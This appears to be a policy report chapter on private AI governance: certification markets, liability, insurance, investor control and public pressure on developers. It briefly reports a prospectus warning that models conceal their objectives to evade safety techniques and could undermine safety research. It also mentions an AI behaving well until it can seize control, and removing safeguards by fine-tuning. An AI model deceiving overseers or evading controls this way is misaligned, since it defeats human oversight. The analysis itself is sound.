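2. A public agency licenses private certifiers whose methods it finds credible and independent.
3. The certifiers compete for customers, and each developer chooses one.
4. The certifier designs and runs the tests and checks the developer's practices.
5. A developer that passes earns a safe harbour, which is legal protection for a company that meets a stated standard.
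6. The agency watches the certifiers and can withdraw a licence.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed the underlying idea from 2019 under the name "regulatory markets". In their version, a developer would have to buy regulatory services from a licensed private regulator, much as drivers in many countries must buy insurance but can choose the insurer.

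Dean Ball's version, set out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is optional. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. It would lose that protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. By then, Ball had disclosed in Hyperdimensional that he consulted for Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of certification.

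California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 with Fathom's support, came closest to putting the idea into law. The state's attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", and developers they certified could have used the certificate as a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The bill stalled in the Senate's Appropriations Committee that May. California's frontier AI law, passed later that year, offers no safe harbour for certification.

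Fathom now calls the certifiers "independent verification organisations". In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, describe a bill introduced in Ohio that would give verified developers weaker legal protection than SB 813 first offered. A court would presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care, but an injured person could still win by proving otherwise. They expect further demand for verification from insurers, who could charge verified developers less, and from governments and companies that buy AI. No state seems to have licensed such an organisation yet. Illinois will directly require outside audits of large developers from 2028, without offering a safe harbour.

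### Objections and replies

#### Developers may choose the easiest certifier

Credit-rating agencies show the danger of letting companies choose and pay their own evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks did this with the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. American regulators had officially recognised these agencies, but that did not prevent the problem.

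Hadfield and Freedman reply that the government would set the required outcome and certifiers would compete on how to verify it. The agency could also revoke a licence if a certifier lost its independence or its methods went out of date. This system works best where failures are frequent enough to count, as with car accidents. With catastrophic risk, the agency cannot wait for results and must judge each certifier's methods in advance. It would also find it hard to revoke a licence if only two or three certifiers existed and every major developer used one of them.

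Assigning certifiers at random, as in Gujarat, would stop companies from shopping around for a certifier, but it would also end most of the competition for customers that is supposed to make certifiers quick and inventive.

#### A safe harbour weakens liability

The threat of a lawsuit gives a developer a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent. If certification brings full immunity, a certified developer has a reason to do only what the certificate requires, and accident victims may go uncompensated.

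The usual reply is to weaken the protection, as Ohio's bill does with its presumption and Ball does with exceptions for gross misconduct. That helps, but it also makes certification less attractive, especially to a developer that doubts anyone would sue successfully. Hadfield and Freedman say that private oversight has no consequences without liability rules behind it. A legislature's offer of relief from liability is therefore useful only if developers already face a real threat of liability.

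#### The state may forget how to regulate

A government that buys all its expertise from outside may lose the ability to tell good work from bad. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. The agency's engineers did not fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

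Supporters answer that governments already lack the expertise, and that supervising a few certifiers takes fewer specialists than testing every model. Both points are true, but the agency would still need staff who can repeat a certifier's tests and challenge the results. Hadfield and Freedman also warn that industry self-regulation can weaken political support for binding rules by making companies look accountable. Licensed certification could do the same if the licensing agency is too weak to revoke licences.

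### Checks that need a trusted outsider

Part of a certifier's job would be to confirm that a developer is still running the model it submitted, with the same safeguards. *Beyond Training*, the study of 20 mechanisms for governing models while they run, suggests that a company could do some of this alone, since 15 of the mechanisms rest on technology that major providers already use commercially. But the study finds that these 15 are ready only if the company running the model cooperates and the users trying to get around them have low or medium capability.

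The study's threat model includes a company that lies about which model it is running or tampers with attestation, the technical evidence meant to identify the model. If the company controls the system that produces this evidence, outsiders may be unable to tell an honest report from a forged one, so someone else has to control or inspect part of the system. A cloud provider could do this for a developer that rents its computers, but Google runs its models in its own data centres, so an outside body would need access there.

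Someone with a copy of a model can remove its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further. Controls outside the model, such as a platform's ability to refuse to serve it, can survive fine-tuning, but they apply only while the model runs on that platform. An audit of the original would not show how the altered copy behaves.

The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreed exactly on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two. None of the 20 is rated adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and a private certifier would have no right to enter that state's data centres.

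## Liability, insurance and investors

The threat of lawsuits makes a safe harbour attractive, and it is also one of several financial pressures that can restrain a developer with no safety regulator. Courts can make the developer pay for the harm it causes, insurers can charge it more for taking risks, and investors can pay less for its shares or refuse to fund it.

Liability is partly a private measure, because private people decide whether to sue, but it still depends on the state, whose courts decide who pays and enforce the judgment. Hadfield and Freedman add that insurers cannot price AI risk without clear liability rules, which only public authorities can make.

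### How liability deters

Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. A company that expects to pay for such injuries will take precautions that cost less than the damages. It also chooses those precautions itself, which is useful when it understands its models better than any official does.

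The threat of liability is real for harms of moderate size. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims, and its insurance did not cover the full amount (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over their son's conversations with ChatGPT, and the company introduced parental controls the following month. State attorneys general were also pressing OpenAI at the time, so the lawsuit may not have been the only cause.

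Liability applies only after harm has occurred. Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, argues in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* that this is a particular weakness with AI, because developers who believe their next model will transform the world and make them far richer may not care much about a lawsuit that drags on for years afterwards.

### When the harm is larger than the company

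Suppose a developer has assets of $100 billion and runs a 0.5% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is:

0.005 × $1 trillion = $5 billion a year

A court cannot take more than the company owns, so the company's own expected loss is much smaller:

0.005 × $100 billion = $0.5 billion a year

Suppose that a safeguard costing $1 billion a year would halve the chance of catastrophe. Society would save $2.5 billion a year in expected harm, but the company would save only $0.25 billion. A company that cares only about its own finances would therefore not adopt it.

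Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it could not pay the damages it might owe. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, points out in Noema that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care whether the disaster gets any larger.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, doubts that developers' inability to pay large damages is the industry's main problem. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, concludes that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive a $20 billion liability, though many start-ups could not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, so it could now survive such a liability too.

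Trout sees more danger in the race for market share, in founders' overconfidence, and in the fact that safety research also helps rivals who did not pay for it. These pressures could lead a company to neglect safety even if it could afford every claim. Trout chose $20 billion because it is roughly the most that insurers could cover, so the finding does not extend to a trillion-dollar catastrophe, which would still bankrupt almost any developer. A high stock-market value would do little to help victims, because the shares would probably collapse as the claims arrived.

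### How much insurance would be enough

An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a financial reason to prevent it. It can inspect AI developers, charge lower premiums to those with good safeguards and refuse to cover reckless ones. Trout notes that insurers have also funded safety research and lobbied for stricter regulation of their customers.

The main danger is moral hazard, where a company takes less care because someone else will pay. Insurers limit it by making the customer pay the first part of any loss and by rejecting claims for losses caused by gross negligence. Insurers have spread good safety practices in some industries, but in others they have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance.

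Compulsory insurance could change the invented company's decision if the insurer charged exactly the expected loss. The safeguard would reduce the premium by 0.25% of the amount insured, so it would pay for itself when:

0.0025 × cover = $1 billion

cover = $400 billion

If the company would also lose its own $100 billion, $300 billion of cover would be enough. Either figure is far beyond what insurers can supply. Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, and only by combining several policies. All American property and casualty insurers together had about $1.1 trillion of capital to absorb unexpected losses, so a single $400 billion policy would put more than a third of it at risk.

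| Amount the company and its insurer could lose | Yearly saving from the safeguard | Worth $1 billion a year to the company? |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion (the company's assets) | $0.25 billion | No |
| $120 billion (its assets and $20 billion of cover) | $0.3 billion | No |
| $400 billion | $1 billion | It breaks even |
| $1 trillion (the whole harm) | $2.5 billion | Yes |

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes an AI insurance system, puts the limit of private insurance at a similar level. Losses in the low tens of billions would strain insurers but not exceed their capacity. Larger disasters, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, would be almost uninsurable.

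### Proposed repairs

#### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. American law already applies this rule to abnormally dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. The rule would help victims who cannot prove negligence because nobody has yet established what counts as reasonable care in AI development.

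Legal scholars disagree about how much AI governance can rely on liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it as a way to fill the gap until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should have the central role.

Strict liability does not increase what a company can pay, and it can even weaken the incentive to take care. Under negligence, the invented company would owe nothing after a catastrophe if it had installed the safeguard, so the safeguard would save it the full $0.5 billion a year. Under strict liability, it would lose everything in a catastrophe even with the safeguard, so the safeguard would save it only $0.25 billion a year. A safeguard costing $0.4 billion a year would be worth buying under negligence but not under strict liability. Negligence loses this advantage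 if courts cannot tell which safeguards a careful developer would have used, which is the problem strict liability is meant to solve.

#### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil also proposes making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Weil observes that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. When a model causes a smaller harm, a court could therefore add punitive damages for the larger disaster the company had risked.

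The invented company escapes $4.5 billion of the $5 billion in harm that it can expect to cause each year. Suppose the same weakness in its models also has a 5% yearly chance of causing a small incident. The punitive damages needed to close the gap are:

$4.5 billion ÷ 0.05 = $90 billion

If the safeguard also halved the chance of small incidents, it would save the company $2.25 billion a year in expected punitive damages. Together with the $0.25 billion saved in ordinary liability, the company would save $2.5 billion, the same amount as society, so it would buy the safeguard.

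The method fails if small incidents are rare. If the chance of one is 2% a year, the damages would have to be $225 billion, more than twice what the company owns. Weil concedes that the method can deter only disasters associated with smaller, more likely incidents. An AI system that behaved well until it was able to seize control would produce no such incidents.

Companies could also eliminate the small incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this problem and replies that the damages should depend heavily on how closely the risk of small incidents is linked to the risk of catastrophe. A court would then have to estimate both that link and the probability of a catastrophe that never happened.

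American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. A $90 billion punitive award would therefore normally require about $10 billion in ordinary damages, and harm on that scale is too large to count as a near miss.

#### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance that increases with their models' dangerous capabilities, according to a talk announcement from Harvard College (2026). Trout supports compulsory insurance but would limit it to catastrophes. Customers and existing law already give developers reasons to prevent many smaller accidents, while ordinary policies exclude the largest ones.

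Trout would encourage the few major developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A single mutual would not have to cut its prices to compete with other insurers, and each member would have a stake in the others' safety, much as nuclear utilities do. The law would ban pure captives, insurers owned by the one company they insure, because a company that used one would only be insuring itself.

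The premium would be hard to set because there has never been an AI catastrophe on which to base the probability. If the invented company's insurer put the chance at 0.05% instead of 0.5%, the safeguard would reduce the premium on $400 billion of cover by only $0.1 billion, and the company would again decline the safeguard. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that insurers will always struggle to control or price criminal misuse. An insurer can inspect a developer but has no influence over people who use the developer's model to attack others.

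For disasters too large for private insurers to cover, Trout suggests that the government could be the insurer of last resort and charge premiums based on risk. The invented company would pay $5 billion a year, or $2.5 billion with the safeguard, so it would buy the safeguard. Trout acknowledges that for risks of human extinction the premium would really be a tax, and suggests spending the money on safety. Government insurance solves the capacity problem, but officials would have to estimate probabilities that even the developers do not know.

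#### A pool like the nuclear industry's

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up an insurance system for American nuclear power. A reactor's owner must accept all liability for harm to the public from an accident and, after a severe release of radiation, waive most legal defences. In return, the law caps what the industry has to pay.

The money comes in two layers. The owner first buys $500 million of private insurance for each site. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025. If an accident costs more than $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool contribute up to $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the total:

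$0.5 billion + (95 × $165.9 million) ≈ $16.3 billion

Congress would decide whether to pay for any damage above that. It has extended the system to the end of 2065.

The worst accident so far, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million. They paid evacuated families' living expenses almost immediately. No accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how well it would work.

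Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares reactor owners the full cost of the worst accidents. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, in which three reactors released radiation, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion. Supporters answer that victims have a secure source of compensation, which ordinary lawsuits might not provide as quickly, or at all.

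Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes adapting the nuclear power industry's liability system to AI. For specified catastrophes, the developer alone would be strictly liable, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. Making only one party liable reduces litigation and saves insurers from covering the same disaster several times.

A liability cap of $16.3 billion would leave the hypothetical company with far less to lose than the $100 billion it risks without a cap, and so with less reason to be careful. Trout would avoid this by setting the cap well above what the developer could pay. But insurers could cover only about $20 billion, so developers would have to supply most of the rest. Ten developers would each have to promise $40 billion to reach $400 billion, and a catastrophe might ruin the whole industry just when those payments were due.

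The nuclear pool also charges every large reactor the same contribution after an accident, regardless of how safe the reactor is. An AI pool would need to charge riskier members more, so it would again face the problem of estimating risk.

### The insurance market in 2025 and 2026

Many ordinary business policies did not mention AI. Insurers probably had to pay for small AI accidents under these policies, because courts tend to interpret unclear wording in the customer's favour. Insurers have been adding exclusions to avoid such claims. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG had no immediate plans to do so. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, was also preparing exclusions for generative AI.

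Exclusions then spread through general liability and professional policies, according to Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*. But in September 2026 most insurers' policies still did not address AI (Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). The head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what the new exclusions cover. For example, if an engineer uses AI to check one calculation and a bridge later fails, an insurer might argue that the loss arose out of AI.

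Most of these exclusions affect businesses that use AI rather than the developers, but they can push risk back to developers because a customer without cover has more reason to demand that the developer promise to pay for any losses. Sellers reports that Anthropic has already made some uncapped promises of this kind.

Some insurers, however, do cover AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI that performs badly. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, links insurance to a standard called AIUC-1. A company can buy insurance for its AI agents after having them audited and tested against the standard, on matters such as security and reliability. In principle, this is better than certification alone, because the insurer loses money if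 the standard is too weak. But these policies are for ordinary business losses, such as those caused by a customer-service agent that gives wrong information.

Frontier developers have little insurance compared with what a catastrophe would cost. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a thousandth of the $400 billion that the hypothetical company would need. Trout adds that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

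### Investors

Investors who consider a developer dangerous can pay less for its shares, vote against its directors, or sue if the company misled them about a risk. But shareholders can lose only what they invested, so the owners of the hypothetical company can lose at most $100 billion and have the same financial reason as its managers to decline the safeguard.

By contrast, a pension fund that owns a little of every large company would gain from the safeguard, because much of the remaining $900 billion of harm might fall on its other investments. But it would need enough votes to insist on one.

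#### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic published the prospectus for its share offering on 26 October 2026. Its section on risks has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, as Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic warned investors that:

- advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity";
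- its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are;
- misaligned models could undermine the safety research that they increasingly carry out;
- the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

Anthropic also told investors that it might delay, restrict or cancel a release that needed more safety testing, even if this hurt its competitive position (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). This disclosure makes it harder for shareholders to complain later that such a decision surprised them.

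Long warnings in a prospectus are weak evidence of caution, because they also protect the company from lawsuits by investors who lose money. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus contains little about risks to anyone but investors, and wants a second prospectus for the public.

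Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, 19 November, despite the warnings, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. They might have risen further without the warnings, but markets price the worst outcomes poorly, because an investor who expects human extinction gains nothing by swapping Anthropic's shares for another company's.

#### Who controls Anthropic

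Anthropic's new shareholders could do little about safety. Through a company, the seven founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the founders' share helps to elect the remaining directors. The public's shares can carry at most 49.9% of the ordinary vote, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The public's shares decide a matter only when most of the founders cannot agree, in which case the founders' share follows the public's vote.

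This arrangement also prevents impatient shareholders from forcing Anthropic to put profit ahead of safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders with large enough holdings can sue to enforce that balance.

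The Trust is a check on the founders, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule it. Safety at Anthropic therefore depends much more on them than on anyone who bought shares in November.

#### Whether shareholder pressure has worked

Shareholders have had little visible effect on how developers handle catastrophic risk. They have put forward several proposals on AI at large technology companies, mostly about misinformation, workers' rights and transparency. One, asking Apple to report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines, failed in 2024 with about 37% of the vote. Such votes are usually advisory, so even a majority would not have forced Apple to act. At Meta and at Alphabet, Google's parent company, the founders hold most of the votes and can defeat any proposal.

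Investors have more influence over a company that still needs their money, but they may not use it to promote safety. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, for example, several investors pressed the board to reverse the decision.

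## Pressure from employees, campaigners and the public

Investors and staff both wanted Sam Altman back at OpenAI in 2023, and the staff's threat to leave probably mattered more than anything the investors said. People who can neither write the rules nor outvote a company's owners can also publish information, stop working for the company or buying from it, and put political pressure on the government to act.

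### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades leading developers about twice a year. A bad grade could embarrass a company in front of customers, recruits and journalists, and give it a reason to improve. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said the purpose of the first edition was "not to shame anybody", according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article.

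The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The indicators for safety frameworks come from SaferAI.

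The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each only in domains they knew well, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 | Governance, July 2026 |
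|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | C- |
| Meta | D | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | D | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

The overall grade is a poor guide to catastrophic risk because all six domains count equally. A company with an F (0 points) for existential safety and a B (3 points) for everything else would average:

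(0 + 5 × 3) ÷ 6 = 2.5

This is a C+, the same grade as Anthropic's, for a company with no credible plan for controlling its most advanced systems.

The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it, or always distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. It also has a stake in two of the ten indicators for information sharing: whether a company completed the institute's own survey, and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised.

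There is little evidence that grades have led companies to change their practice. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, but the institute notes that several companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Grades for existential safety were all Ds and Fs in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025) and again in July.

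The Index does seem to bring out information. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, and its answer was unflattering, since outsiders finished their tests only after OpenAI's staff had been using the model widely for some time. But companies can ignore the survey, as xAI did this year after answering the previous one.

### Employees who speak out or leave

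Employees see things at their companies that the Index cannot cover. An employee's warning can lead to change if the employee is free to speak, outsiders believe the warning, and the company fears losing more staff or facing an investigation. Contracts often prevent employees from speaking freely. A non-disclosure agreement bars them from revealing confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts.

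In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement that also barred them from mentioning it. Those who refused risked losing company shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Within a week of the report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the agreement. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the terms.

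The pressure worked because Vox had documents, current staff had a personal stake in the outcome, and OpenAI could fix the problem with a memo. This did not directly make any model safer, but it let former employees describe what they had seen.

The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while much of what worried them was legal. They asked developers for four things:

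- no agreements that forbid criticism about risk;
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- a culture that allows open criticism;
- no retaliation against staff who go public after other channels have failed.

No leading developer seems to have accepted all four. In its July 2026 Index, the Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. A year earlier, only OpenAI had done so. California law now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, so Anthropic's policy cannot be credited to campaigners alone.

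The published policies offer several ways to report a concern, some anonymous. They are much weaker on what happens afterwards, and even the best companies scored at or near zero on checking that the system works. The Index's reviewers also thought several companies' conduct fell short of their policies. Meta did worst because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement.

#### Resignations

Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team working on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's board set up a safety committee that included Altman. The timing suggests a connection, although the dispute over exit agreements was also putting pressure on the company in those weeks. Leike joined Anthropic, so OpenAI also lost his expertise to a rival.

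In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at another company, resigned from Anthropic. Coxon warned of unsafe development and said developers were underestimating what AI could do, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before receiving stock options. This made the warning harder to dismiss as self-interested.

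Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed with Coxon and said the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei called for companies to pace AI development and promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic. No public evidence links the resignation to his announcement. Anthropic was already discussing common standards with its rivals, and a commitment of that size probably took more than four days to prepare.

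A resignation also removes a critic from the company. If the most worried people leave first, those who remain are less likely to object to the next decision. Collective action avoids this problem while it lasts. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025. The Index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also reversed earlier bans on military use.

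#### Customers

Customers can get results even faster than employees. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained that they had lost a warmer companion. OpenAI could foresee cancellations and knew how to prevent them, so it restored the old model for paying customers within days.

That episode also shows why customers are an unreliable check on catastrophic risk. They noticed a change in the model's personality, but they cannot see whether its weights are poorly protected against theft. They may even prefer the riskier product if safeguards make the safer one refuse more requests.

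### Open letters and protests

Most campaigns on catastrophic risk try to influence companies through governments. The campaigners are private citizens, but they usually want a law or a treaty.

| Campaign | Demand | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (March 2023) | Developers should stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments should step in if they refuse | More than 30,000 signatures |
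| Statement on AI Risk (May 2023) | The world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war | More than 350 signatures at launch |
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support | More than 100,000 signatures within weeks |
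| PauseAI (from 2023) | An international treaty to pause training of the most powerful AI systems | Volunteer groups in several countries, with dozens of people at typical early protests |

No company paused in response to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter. The Statement on AI Risk, from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, asked for much less. It was a single sentence that proposed no policy, which allowed the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to sign it. Their signatures made it harder for politicians to dismiss the risk of extinction as science fiction. But the White House had called the heads of leading AI companies to a meeting before the statement appeared, so the statement cannot have started the talks that led to the July 2023 pledges.

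The call to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, drew support from a wider range of people, including Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Developers would find such a strong demand difficult to sign, since several of them say they are trying to build such a system. Changing their behaviour therefore depends on legislators, who must decide that voters care enough and then agree on a law.

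PauseAI's best-documented campaign tried to hold Google to the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. It published a short one about three weeks later, after critical press coverage. In June, PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. That November, Google published the model card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day it launched the model. The campaign may have helped, but new European duties on developers had also come into force in August.

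A letter about OpenAI's structure is a clearer example of success. In April 2025 more than 30 people, including Hinton and several former OpenAI employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the company's plan to remove its nonprofit's control over the business. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The letter was only one source of pressure, since Elon Musk was also suing over the plan. But it went to officials who had the legal power to block the change, and gave them arguments for doing so.

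More dramatic protests have achieved less. In September 2025 activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, wanted Demis Hassabis to say that Google DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if its rivals did too. A few months later Hassabis voiced support for such a pause, but nobody has shown that the strike influenced him, and Google DeepMind kept building models.

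### Whether the watchdogs are independent

All these forms of pressure depend on outsiders the public can trust. In late 2026, critics argued that developers, particularly Anthropic, had become too close to the groups that should be watching them.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety organised the statement and that its signatories seldom agree about AI. They include the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said they were all wary of a company that had come to see its own dominance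 as good for everyone.

*Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the following evening. Investors seemed unmoved, since the shares rose sharply that day.

The statement criticises Anthropic itself. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) turns to the organisations that monitor the company, and reports that Anthropic's allies back groups that warn about AI. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a more detailed case about the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of 12 research organisations that wants developers to accept embedded evaluators. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, for example, worked for OpenAI and for a charity that funds AI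 safety work before co-founding Guidelight, one of the organisations Bak-Coleman examines.

Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors funded the groups that evaluated oil companies. METR's own conflict-of-interest policy uses a similar test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew about a conflict would trust the assessment materially less.

Some of the funding is publicly documented. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested early in Anthropic and has since moved his stake into a charitable vehicle. He and Cari Tuna are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety work. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, led Anthropic's first big investment round and co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

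These ties do not predict what people say about Anthropic. Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chair and president, signed the statement against Anthropic. So did David Krueger, one of the seven experts who had graded the companies for the Index, in which Anthropic ranked first. The accusers have ties of their own. The Center for AI Safety has received grants from Open Philanthropy, and Hendrycks has advised Anthropic's rival xAI for a salary of one dollar.

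Those under suspicion have responded in different ways. METR discloses its social ties and refuses money from AI companies. Anthropic has looked beyond METR and was in early talks in October with Hugging Face, whose co-founder Thomas Wolf signed the statement a month later. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) rejects a broader accusation, that companies exaggerate the danger to win rules that favour them. It cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 10% or higher. The survey is a good answer to the claim that companies invented the danger, but it doesn't show whether evaluators are too close to those companies.

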